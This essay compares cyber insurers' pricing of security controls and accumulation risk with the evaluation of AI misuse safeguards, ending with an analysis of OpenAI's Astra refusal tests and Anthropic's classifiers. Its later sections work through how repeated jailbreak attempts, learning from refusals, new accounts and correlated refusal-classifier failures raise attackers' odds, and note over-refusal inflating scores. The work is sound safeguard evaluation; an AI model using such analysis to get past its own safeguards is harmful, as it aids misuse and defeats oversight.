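The insurer then adds a loading for events that hit many clients at once, such as the failure of a shared cloud service, because it has to hold capital against them and investors expect a return on that capital. CyberCube, a company that models these events, estimated that in 2023 about $8 billion of US premium required $20 billion of capital, enough for an event expected once in 250 years. If investors want a 10% annual return, the capital costs $2 billion a year, or 25 cents of every premium dollar. Suppose expenses and profit take another 30 cents. The remaining 45 cents have to cover the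 expected payment of $26,200, so the premium is about $58,200.

A client's own controls may do little about a failure at its cloud provider. But an insurer that multiplies the whole premium by a security factor also discounts the part that covers such failures.

### The first Marsh McLennan study

A control credit should depend on how much less clients lose when they have the control. Marsh McLennan's 2023 study tried to measure this by matching organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and notices of possible claims. For each yes-or-no question, the analysts divided the share of organisations answering no that had an incident by the share among those answering yes, and called the result signal strength. A signal strength of 2 means organisations without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

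Automated hardening scored highest, at 5.58. Hardening means applying secure settings to servers, applications and other systems, and an automated tool restores the settings if they change. Control over administrator privileges on individual computers scored 2.92. Endpoint security, which protects devices such as laptops, scored 2.23, while security monitoring and patching serious flaws within a week both scored 2.19. In its announcement, Marsh McLennan (2023) described organisations with hardening as "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident.

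That comparison depends on very few organisations without automated hardening, because 96% of those in the study had it. If the overall incident rate of 9.6% applies to the same group, about 8% of organisations with hardening had an incident and about 45% of those without it did. In a group of 1,000, 40 organisations would lack hardening and 18 of them would have had an incident. A company that hasn't automated its basic settings when nearly all its peers have may well have other problems, and the broker's method can't separate the effect of those problems from the effect of hardening. Even if hardening caused the whole difference, extending it to all 40 would prevent only about 15 of the group's 96 incidents.

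The results for multi-factor authentication are another reason for caution. Requiring it for remote logins scored 1.25, but requiring it for administrators scored 0.85 and requiring it for the most sensitive data scored 0.84. Taken literally, the last two scores mean that organisations with the control had more incidents. Marsh McLennan sensibly interpreted a score below one as no discernible effect, but the same doubt should apply to scores slightly above one, and the broker published no margins of error that would help resolve it. Organisations that answered yes to all three questions had a higher combined score of 1.44.

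Marsh McLennan tested each control separately and warned readers not to multiply the scores, because organisations tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the top three scores would imply that an organisation with all three controls was 36 times less likely to have an incident. Insurers' formulas often multiply security factors, but the narrow range allowed for each factor limits the resulting error.

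### Did the ranking change?

Network hardening appears to have kept first place in Marsh McLennan's second study, in August 2025. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the version on the company's website, ranks hardening first and incident response planning fifth. The Business Wire announcement omitted hardening and ranked incident response planning fourth, behind endpoint detection, monitoring and staff training. That omission is probably why endpoint detection seemed to have taken first place. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) departed further from the results by putting incident response planning first.

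The order changed lower down. Control of administrator privileges ranked second in 2023, but neither it nor patching is in the top five in 2025. This is partly due to differences in method. For example, incident response could not have ranked in 2023 because the broker left it out to concentrate on controls that prevent incidents. Insurance Portal reports that the questions also change as threats do.

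Adoption also changed between the two studies. According to Risk & Insurance, the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. When almost every organisation has a control, the comparison depends on the few that lack it. The patching figures may not be comparable, because the 53% in 2023 counted only targets of a week or less. Chance could also have moved some controls up or down the ranking. An insurer that changed its credits every time the ranking changed would be reacting partly to noise.

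The 2025 study's more useful results concern how fully an organisation deploys a control. Marsh McLennan found that each extra 25% of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other types. (In phishing, attackers trick people into giving up their logins.) Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) also reports that endpoint detection worked better in blocking mode.

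Two companies can truthfully say they use endpoint detection when one has it on a quarter of its computers and the other has it on all of them. If the 10% reductions for each additional quarter of coverage compound, the second company is 27% less likely to have a breach (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73). A client's expected loss would then fall from $48,000 at quarter coverage to about $35,000 at full coverage. The same problem arises with Astra, whose monitor for unauthorised actions does not cover every interface customers can use to access the model.

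### Well-run firms and the problem of confounding

In the 2025 study, organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. A 13% reduction would lower the invented client's chance of a claim from 4% to 3.48% and its expected loss from $48,000 to $41,760. On this evidence, the insurer might give a credit of $6,240.

Practising for the aftermath of a breach seems an odd way to prevent one, though. Tom Reagan of Marsh McLennan credits secondary benefits, such as better security habits and better use of other controls. But companies that hold rehearsals may also tend to have competent managers and enough security staff, and would have fewer breaches anyway. Good management would then be what statisticians call a confounder, a third factor that affects both the control and the losses and makes the control look more effective than it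 is.

Confounding could account for the entire 13%. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 well-run clients, each with a 3% chance of a claim, and 1,000 badly run clients, each with a 5% chance. Rehearsals have no effect at all, but 640 of the well-run clients hold them and only 360 of the badly run ones do. The expected claims are:

- clients with rehearsals: 640 × 3% + 360 × 5% = 37.2 claims, a rate of 3.72%
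- clients without rehearsals: 360 × 3% + 640 × 5% = 42.8 claims, a rate of 4.28%

The rate is 13% lower among clients that rehearse, even though rehearsing did nothing to lower it. An insurer could detect this by comparing well-run clients that rehearse with well-run clients that don't, if it could reliably identify well-run clients. It could also offer rehearsals to a random half of its clients and compare their later claims with those of the other half.

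The real effect of rehearsals may be between nothing and 13%. If they cause 5 of the 13 points (an illustrative figure), a client that starts holding them reduces its expected loss by $2,400 a year, to $45,600. This reduction is much less than the $6,240 credit.

An insurer doesn't always need to know the cause. If clients that already rehearse have fewer claims, $41,760 may be the right estimate for them. But it is too low for clients that hold a rehearsal just to get the credit the insurer advertises. Their expected loss is $45,600, so a thousand such policies priced at $41,760 cost the insurer $3.84 million a year more than it had planned for.

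AI developers do need to know why losses are low, because when they say safeguards minimize a risk, they imply that it would be greater without them. A year without disasters would not show this, because few capable attackers may have tried to use the model, or attackers may already have had other tools that were just as good.

Confounding can hide a real benefit too. Financial firms invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more. Companies may also add a control after an attack, which could be one reason multi-factor authentication scored poorly in the 2023 study.

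### What other studies add

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academics, of how security measures related to what happened at real organisations. The most consistent evidence was for reducing the number of ways into a network, which includes hardening, and for applying patches quickly. That supports Marsh McLennan's result for hardening, though not independently, since the broker's 2023 study is one of the 18. Pain and Romanosky list both Woods and Seymour as affiliated with Coalition, whose data the review also uses, but the review doesn't recommend any particular security product, so commercial bias is less of a worry.

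Some of the clearest numbers come from insurers' own claims data. Coalition's clients were 33% more likely to make a claim if they had one unresolved critical flaw, and 3.69 times as likely if they ran software that its maker no longer supported. At-Bay, another insurer, found a claim frequency of 0.19% among firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers, against 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. Insurers can observe many of these measures from outside, so they don't have to rely on the client's word. But a firm that still runs its own email server may differ from one using Google in many other ways.

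A client's size often predicts losses better than its controls do. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of a claim. An academic study of web hosting companies found that the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the statistical model explained only another 3%. Insurers therefore have some reason to start from a base rate for the client's size and give only modest credit for controls.

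The measured benefit of multi-factor authentication depends heavily on whether the unit is an account or an organisation. A Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%. Marsh McLennan's combined score of 1.44 for whole organisations amounts to a reduction of only 31%. Both figures could be right, because an attacker who can't get into one account may find another that lacks the protection, or get in without a login. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers.

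They also point to a sign of confounding in the ransomware data. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. An extra login step has no obvious bearing on whether a victim can recover its files, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in general.

Most of these studies measure how often incidents happen, and there is less evidence on what they cost. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of its claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, and attributes this to larger companies' investment in security, detection and response. But as with the fall in ransom payments among Aon's clients, we can't tell from the trend how much of it came from controls. If a control did halve the average claim, the invented client's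 expected loss would fall to $24,000, a far bigger saving than from 13% fewer claims.

In an earlier review of academic studies, Woods and Böhme (2021) asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". Woods and Seymour are more hopeful, partly because they could use industry data. They accept that few of the studies can establish causes, but argue that a correlation deserves more trust when there is a technical reason to expect it. A patch closes a hole that attackers are known to use, so a credit for fast patching has a firmer basis than a credit for rehearsals.

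They are much more sceptical of figures from hypothetical tests. In one such test, researchers drew 200 software flaws at random and checked them against four imaginary companies. The controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK government security scheme, fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected at least one company. But the researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly, which many do not, and real attackers choose the flaws that work rather than picking at random. An insurer that treated the result as a 98.5% reduction in claims would cut the invented client's expected loss from $48,000 to $720.

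## Check the estimate against the ways insurers have been wrong

An insurer that priced a policy on an expected loss of $720 would soon find out from its claims that the figure was wrong. Cyber insurers have had to correct their estimates in this way several times. Clients have declared controls they did not have, criminals have changed their methods faster than insurers could change their prices, and single events have hit thousands of organisations at once, including some with policies that insurers had not priced for a cyberattack. A developer could overrate its safeguards in any of these ways.

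### A control that covered only the firewall

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. Its president signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. Travelers issued a policy that took effect on 4 April. The policy was for $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Ransomware hit the company in May.

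Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated the attack and alleged that ICS had multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, meaning to treat it as though it had never existed. ICS agreed the following month, and no judge ever ruled on the allegations. In a joint filing described by Insurance Journal, the two sides declared the policy void from its inception, with no cover for any claim.

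If Travelers was right, ICS had the control but used it in only one place, which a yes-or-no question on a form can't reveal. Travelers also had a reason to look more closely, because ICS had told it about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, when hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. Multi-factor authentication is meant to stop that kind of login. ICS said it had improved its security since then, and Travelers says it learned otherwise only after the second attack.

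A few such clients can make the estimate for the whole group too low. In the patient database example, multi-factor authentication cut an attack's chance of success from 30% to 10%. Suppose one in five clients who declare the control don't really have it. The average chance of success is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%, and the insurer's losses are 40% higher than it planned for, even though the control works as expected wherever clients have installed it.

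Rescission freed Travelers from the claim, but ICS still had to deal with the ransomware. Similarly, a developer that finds a gap in its safeguards can close the gap or withdraw the model, but it can't undo attacks that people have already carried out.

### Ransomware outran the claims data

Before 2019, cyber insurers paid mostly for data breaches and privacy lawsuits, which took two or three years or longer to settle. *Cyber Market Report 2024* (2024) describes how ransomware then caused large losses that arrived quickly, because at first about 85% of victims paid the ransom. According to Fitch's figures in Carrier Management (2021), the average payment on a closed claim under a cyber-only policy rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $359,000 in 2020.

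An insurer could have estimated its control credits correctly and still lost money. If the invented client's average claim had grown by the same proportion, its expected loss would have risen from $48,000 to about $119,000, even if the number of claims stayed the same. Suppose the insurer gave full credit for a control that really does prevent 13% of losses, but applied it to the old $48,000. It would have charged for an expected loss of $41,760 when the actual expected loss was about $103,000. A developer runs the same risk when it measures what share of attacks its safeguards stop and the number or skill of the attackers then changes.

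The table's loss ratios to 2023, prices and ransomware counts are Aon's, taken from the American Academy of Actuaries' conference presentation *Cyber* (2025). The last two loss ratios come from AM Best. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* reports that AM Best's 2025 figure was 4.3 points higher than the year before.

| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Price change for renewing clients, final quarter | Ransomware events, final quarter (first quarter of 2019 = 1) |
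|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% | | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 67% | +12% | 5.8 |
| 2021 | 67% | +123% | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 45% | −1% | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 42% | −10% | 14.5 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | −5% | 10.9 |
| 2025 | 53.0% | | |

Insurers were slow to raise prices. In the first quarter of 2020, there were 3.7 times as many ransomware events as a year earlier, but renewing clients paid only 3% more. Prices did not double until the third quarter of 2021. Another warning was the industry's loss ratio, which rose in 2020 for the third year in a row, according to S&P Global. Some delay is unavoidable because insurers can't reprice most policies until they come up for renewal.

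Insurers eventually raised prices sharply and tightened their terms. At Aon's average rates, a client paying $10,000 at the end of 2019 would have paid about $25,000 two years later. Most insurers made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. In 2021, according to the NAIC, US insurers' premiums rose 75% while the number of policies fell by nearly 7%. By 2022 the loss ratio was back to 45%.

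That recovery is good evidence that cyber insurers can correct a bad estimate within two or three years, but weaker evidence that the controls they demanded reduced losses. Aon's premium totals were $4.83 billion for 2021 and $7.22 billion for 2022. Multiplying each total by that year's loss ratio gives about $3.2 billion in claims costs for each year. (This is rough, because insurers calculate loss ratios on premiums earned during the year, which lag behind premiums written.) The ratio improved because insurers collected about 50% more in premiums while losses stayed about the same.

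Events outside the insurers' control also helped the 2022 recovery. *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022* reports that AM Best credited the recovery to higher prices, tighter underwriting and a drop in ransomware attacks. *Cyber Market Report 2024* attributes that drop to the start of the war in Ukraine and government action against the leading gangs. An insurer that attributed the whole improvement to its clients' new controls would have repeated the confounding mistake.

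The 2023 figures are better evidence for the controls. Ransomware events more than tripled that year and prices fell, yet the loss ratio also fell slightly. By 2024 only 32% of victims were paying, and *Cyber Market Report 2024* gives better backups and more awareness of the drawbacks of paying as the probable reasons. Backups are a control, and this is what we would expect if they worked. But Aon counts incidents at all organisations, insured or not, and the 2023 loss ratio may be too low. Insurers reported some losses without allowing for later growth, which can add 50% or more, and two insurers with $430 million of premiums between them reported loss ratios of 4.3% and zero.

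The ransomware years hurt insurers but did not ruin the business. *U.S. Cyber Insurance Maintains Strong Profits; Premium Growth Slows* (Fitch Ratings, 2024) reports an average loss ratio of 48% on cyber-only policies over nine years, including both bad years. Insurers could recover because they received claims promptly and could reprice policies every year. A developer can update a classifier faster than an insurer can reprice a policy, but it receives no claims that would show an update is needed.

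### One event, many claims

Ransomware claims in 2020 came mostly one client at a time. Insurers worry more about accumulation, in which one event causes losses to many policyholders.

In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles billing and prescriptions for most US hospitals. They used a working login for a remote access portal, on an account where the company had not enforced multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth later put the total cost at more than $2.3 billion. Dyson and Adeel (2024) explain that UnitedHealth insured itself, so insurers were unlikely to pay its costs. But CyberCube estimated that the attack exposed up to 189,000 other organisations. An underwriter could have inspected every computer in a small clinic without learning that a poorly protected account at Change Healthcare could stop the clinic from getting paid.

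NotPetya showed in June 2017 how far one event could spread. The malware began in an update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached companies around the world within hours. It displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was to destroy data. The US and UK governments attributed it to the Russian military. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The malware disabled some 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed losses of about $1.4 billion.

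Merck made the claim on its property insurance, which insurers price mainly for events such as fires and storms. Its "all risks" policies did not exclude malware, so insurers had taken on a large cyber risk without charging for it. The industry calls this *silent cyber*. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that a Russian military operation fell under their exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in late 2021 because a policyholder would reasonably read the exclusion as applying to traditional warfare. An appeal court agreed in May 2023. The insurers still contesting about $700 million of the claim settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

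The insurers had relied on a war exclusion that no court had tested against a cyberattack, and it took more than six years to find out that it didn't hold. Insurers have since rewritten the wording. The American Academy of Actuaries describes the Lloyd's Market Association's new war exclusions as market-leading, but no catastrophe has tested them yet. Silent cyber hasn't gone away either, and *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that it is gradually entering property and casualty policies.

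On 19 July 2024, a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and left them unable to restart. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike soon had a fix, but staff had to apply it to each machine by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights, and Fortune 500 companies alone lost about $5.4 billion.

Falcon is endpoint detection software, one of the controls that earn clients a lower premium. It probably did reduce each client's risk on an ordinary day, but because so many clients had installed it, a single fault could disrupt many of them at once. An insurer that rewards thousands of clients for buying the same leading product increases its own accumulation, meaning its exposure to many claims from one event.

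Only part of the damage was insured, partly because many policies pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted several hours. Estimates of the insured loss varied by a factor of five, even though the event had already happened and everyone knew its cause. CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*), and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. The analytics firm Parametrix thought insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500 loss, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

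### How a catastrophe model works

Claims history can't tell an insurer much about events this rare, so it uses a catastrophe model, which simulates them. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2020) sets out an early framework, developed with the modelling company RMS. In outline, the modellers:

1. list the kinds of event that could hit many clients, such as a long outage at a cloud provider, and give each a yearly probability
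2. work out which insured companies each event would reach, usually from the software and suppliers they depend on
3. estimate each company's loss, which varies with its revenue and how long the disruption lasts
4. apply each policy's deductible and limit, and add up what the insurer would pay
5. simulate many thousands of years and rank them by total loss

If the modellers simulate 10,000 years, the 50th largest annual loss is the 1-in-200 loss. The insurer has a 0.5% chance of losing at least that much in any one year.

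Hurricane modellers can check their work against a century of storms, but cyber modellers have only a handful of events, and attackers keep changing what they do. The first side-by-side comparison of cyber models, in 2019, found no consensus on how likely extreme events were or how much they would cost, according to RMS (2019), which took part. Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019) reported that a study that year by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube put the 1-in-100 loss for the US market at $14.6 billion. That was more than six times US insurers' cyber premiums in 2019.

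In 2023, Guy Carpenter ran a larger test, putting 1.8 million real policies through the three longest-established models (Intelligent Insurer, *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*, 2023). The models estimated losses of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200 event, and a proportionally wider range of $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50 event (Insurance Insider ILS, *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging*). The modellers apparently disagree more about how often serious events will happen than about how bad the worst would be.

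The vendors disagree because they make different assumptions. ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* explains that CyberCube, whose estimates tended to be the highest, assumes that a ransomware event would hit more of the insured companies and counts financial fraud among the costs of data theft. All three vendors differed on what a cloud outage would cost each company. These are judgements about events that have not happened, so claims data can't yet settle them.

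It isn't clear that the gap is closing. Carrier Management (2023) quotes the broker Guy Carpenter as finding that results "are gradually converging" as better data arrives. A year later, after all three vendors had updated their models, Guy Carpenter found that modelled losses were not necessarily converging.

The choice of model directly affects price. If insurers worldwide must hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 event and investors want a 10% return on it, as in the earlier pricing example, the capital costs $1.56 billion a year on the lowest estimate and $3.34 billion on the highest. Spread over a world market of about $14.5 billion in premiums, that is 11 or 23 cents of each premium dollar, a difference larger than most individual control credits.

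Regulators have tried to check insurers' resilience by setting a scenario and asking what each firm would lose. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority included cyber scenarios in its 2022 insurance stress test and judged the sector resilient overall. Such a result depends heavily on the choice of scenario. *Cyber Market Report 2024* says that catastrophe models seem to have missed one of the three big events of early 2024. It doesn't say which, but CrowdStrike is the most likely, since the other two were familiar kinds of ransomware attack.

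The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics want supervisors to widen their tests to include cyber incidents and failures of critical infrastructure. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, gives their reasons: three companies controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, and three process 97% of credit card transactions. They conclude in their study that private insurers cannot cover extreme accumulations of cyber losses alone, and they call for public money to help. Swiss Re would benefit from that arrangement, though the concentration it describes is real. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves from these events, is also concentrated. The NAIC reports that five reinsurers have about 62% of the cyber market.

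### What a control does in the worst year

An example shows why an insurer has to keep accumulation separate from ordinary losses. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with the invented client's expected loss of $48,000 a year from ordinary incidents. Each year there is also a 1% chance of an event that costs 2,000 of the clients $1.2 million each, or $2.4 billion in total. Every client then adopts a control that halves ordinary losses but has no effect on the event.

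| | Without the control | With the control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses in an average year | $480 million | $240 million | 50% |
| Expected yearly cost of the event (1% × $2.4 billion) | $24 million | $24 million | none |
| Total expected loss | $504 million | $264 million | 48% |
| Loss in a year when the event happens | $2,880 million | $2,640 million | 8% |

This control looks excellent on average but hardly matters in the year that could bankrupt the insurer. Even if the event were four times as likely, the control would still look good because it would cut the total expected loss by 42%. Someone who looked only at averages could therefore be badly wrong about the event and never notice.

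A generous credit can leave the insurer less able to cover its losses in an event year, even when the control makes clients safer. If the insurer sets premiums at twice the expected loss, it collects $1,008 million before the control is in place, and its payouts in an event year exceed premiums by $1,872 million. If it then passes the full saving from the control on to clients, premiums fall to $528 million and the shortfall in an event year grows to $2,112 million.

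Real controls can still help in a shared event, as good backups would have helped a company hit by NotPetya. But *Refocusing the lens*, Guy Carpenter's study of the models, supports the general pattern. It reports that a company's industry and country matter less in the most extreme events, because the affected companies' losses are so closely linked.

OpenAI's claim about Astra concerns severe harm, so the bottom row is the relevant comparison. Safeguards that stop nearly all everyday misuse could cut the average harm by half or more and still do little about severe harm.

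### Falling prices in 2026

AI-enabled attacks are now showing whether insurers have learned from 2020, and insurers have had plenty of warning. In June 2026, Insurance Business' *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026) covered an alert from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In August, Andrew Bailey, writing as chair of the international Financial Stability Board, called frontier AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system. He wrote that the models were changing "the speed, scale and economics" of attacks, as Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports.

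That article's headline refers to a Federal Reserve survey, which is weaker evidence. The share of market participants naming AI as a risk to US financial stability rose from 30% to 50%, but the survey had only about 20 respondents, and some of them were worried about share prices.

Even so, cyber insurance has kept getting cheaper. US prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, and the cuts in that quarter and the one before were the steepest of the run, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). In October, Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, noted that warnings from JPMorgan's chief executive about Anthropic's Mythos model had not affected cyber insurers' prices, "at least not yet". Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, thought prices might soon stop falling,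 since clients were finding further reductions harder to get.

Insurers are still working out how to model the new attacks. In September 2026, CyberCube published a framework that sorts AI-related losses into six families. One covers criminals using AI as a weapon, and another covers failures of a shared model or supplier, which could hit all its users at once. The framework leaves each insurer to decide which of its policies would pay. CyberCube also points out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for.

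Older catastrophe models leave out attacks aimed at many clients, a gap that looks especially important for AI. *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a Cyber Industry Steering Group paper by two insurance companies, a broker and Moody's, calls these attacks the "missing link" of catastrophe models. In 2023, criminals reached more than 2,700 organisations through one flaw in the MOVEit file-sharing software. Such campaigns used to be limited by skilled labour, because each victim took up some of an expert's time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run used about $50 of computing. At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $50,000, though many attempts on real networks would fail. Losses that insurers now treat as separate incidents could start occurring together.

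Insurers may have good reason to cut prices. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, argues in *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) that the media exaggerate the danger and that defenders have the advantage. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Insurers see claims before almost anyone else and have their own money at stake. They are also cutting prices from a high level. At Aon's average rates, a client who paid $10,000 in 2019 was still paying about $21,000 at the end of 2024.

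Even the rising loss ratio fits this optimistic view, because the ratio goes up when prices fall and claims stay the same. A price cut of about 8% would be enough to move it from 48.7% to 53% with no increase in attacks.

The pessimistic reading is that prices reflect competition and are weak evidence of risk. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* that commercial insurance of all kinds had been getting cheaper for nine quarters in a row. Investors have also been putting money into cyber cover. The American Academy of Actuaries counted nine new reinsurers at the start of 2025, when some reinsurance prices fell by as much as 20%. The large events of 2024 barely affected the terms. An underwriter who expects AI to raise losses next year can't charge for it today if a rival will take the client at the old price.

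Losses also take time to appear in claims. Third-party claims rose 30% in 2025, and AM Best expects them to make future losses less certain because they take longer to settle. Attacks are also getting cheaper to carry out, according to an Anthropic threat report covered in *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026). In early 2020 insurers raised prices by only 3%, although ransomware was already at several times its earlier level, so a calm market now is weak evidence that the risk is low.

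The pessimistic reading explains cyber insurance prices better, because they are following the rest of the commercial insurance market. Those prices are therefore weak evidence for or against the pessimists' view of the attacks, and a developer could not reasonably cite cheap cyber insurance as a sign that its safeguards are working.

The number of claims is a better guide, because competition between insurers doesn't affect it directly. US insurers received almost 40% more claims in 2024 than in 2023 on a nearly unchanged number of policies, although the NAIC changed its reporting form that year. All of those claims came before any model that OpenAI rates Critical. The figures for 2026 won't be complete until insurers file their annual statements in 2027, when Astra will have been on sale for months.

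## Read the safeguard tests

Astra has no record of past losses to study, so most of what outsiders know about its safeguards comes from tests that OpenAI ran or commissioned before release. Astra refused 91.5% of hostile cyber prompts, and four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These results look good, but neither shows how likely the safeguards are to stop a determined attacker.

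### Refusals on a fixed list of prompts

The 91.5% comes from a static test, in which the developer prepares hostile prompts in advance and counts how many the model refuses. OpenAI reports scores of 57% for GPT-5.5, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for Astra. Two cheaper models in Astra's family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 79.8% and 87.5%.

Astra's 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, about the width we would expect from 350 prompts. The top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is 64.1%, so the gap is too large to be due to chance, and Astra is much better at refusing prompts like these. Astra's interval accounts for luck in which prompts were chosen, but not for attackers who write different kinds of prompts.

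OpenAI's biology results show how much the choice of prompts matters. On OpenAI's own jailbreak prompts for high-risk biology, the score rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested both models on requests it chose and found that refusals rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. The tests also differed in method, so the results don't conflict. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would think Astra's safeguards had improved far more than a reader who saw only SecureBio's. OpenAI's summary of Astra's safeguards gives no outside refusal rate for cyber prompts to compare with the 91.5%.

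A model can also score well by refusing too much, and one that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.3% with Astra. That is a modest loss in exchange for the extra refusals, but the loss could be much larger in other tests, and readers couldn't tell if only the refusal rate were published.

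### Ten tries instead of one

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each try has an 8.5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- in 10 tries: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%
- in 34 tries: 1 − 0.915³⁴ = 95%

An attacker's chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in ten tries is between 44% and 71%, based on the two ends of Astra's confidence interval. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is 99.5%. An attacker would need about 12 tries on average to succeed against Astra, compared with 2.4 against GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure Astra is five times harder to break, which is a real improvement, but 12 tries could take only a few minutes.

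Real tries are not independent. Repeating a prompt usually achieves less than sending a new one. In the extreme case, 8.5% of prompts work every time and the rest never do, so someone who repeats one prompt ten times still has only an 8.5% chance of success. But attackers also learn from refusals. If this doubles their chance per try to 17% from the sixth try onwards, the chance of at least one success in ten rises to 75%.

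If an attacker's first success is a universal jailbreak, the 8.5% success rate per try no longer applies to them or to anyone else who learns the method. OpenAI can limit the damage by acting against accounts that keep probing. An attacker who loses an account after three tries has had a 23% chance of success, but can get more tries by opening another account.

The 91.5% also leaves out most of the safeguards. It measures only the model's own refusals, and in the public product a classifier may still block an answer the model gives. If the classifier stops 90% of what gets past the model, the chance of success per try falls to 0.085 × 0.10, or 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries falls to 8%. If the prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, the classifier might stop only half of them, and the chance over ten tries would be 35%.

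So we need to know how often the classifier catches prompts that have already got past the model's refusals. That rate may be much lower than its rate for harmful prompts in general. To address this in biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

OpenAI's biggest change to its safeguards against cyber misuse seems to have been to the model itself. *Path to Astra*, its announcement, describes further investment in the model's own refusals. OpenAI also reports that its reasoning monitor, the slower of the two classifiers that check each conversation, has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5" in offline tests. The jump from 59% to 91.5% is therefore not evidence that every layer improved equally.

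### What a classifier catches

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to separate Fable, which anyone can use, from Mythos. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, released in June, tests this system on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws on which Astra scored 100%. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (99.3%).

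The detection rate is high, but nobody in the test was trying to hide anything. The 410 attempts were also just ten tries at each of 41 flaws, so they are less varied than you might expect from the total. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt. An attacker can keep whatever the model has produced by then, so the protection depends on how far the model has got.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that by September the classifiers could "fully saturate" an evaluation of how many harmful examples they flag. Once a classifier gets a perfect score, the test can't show whether another one is better.

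A detection rate also depends on what the developer counts as harmful. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as installing patches. What it blocks can change from one model to the next. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had blocked more often. That change helps defenders and might help some attackers, but it can't lower the detection rate because the classifier is no longer supposed to catch those searches.

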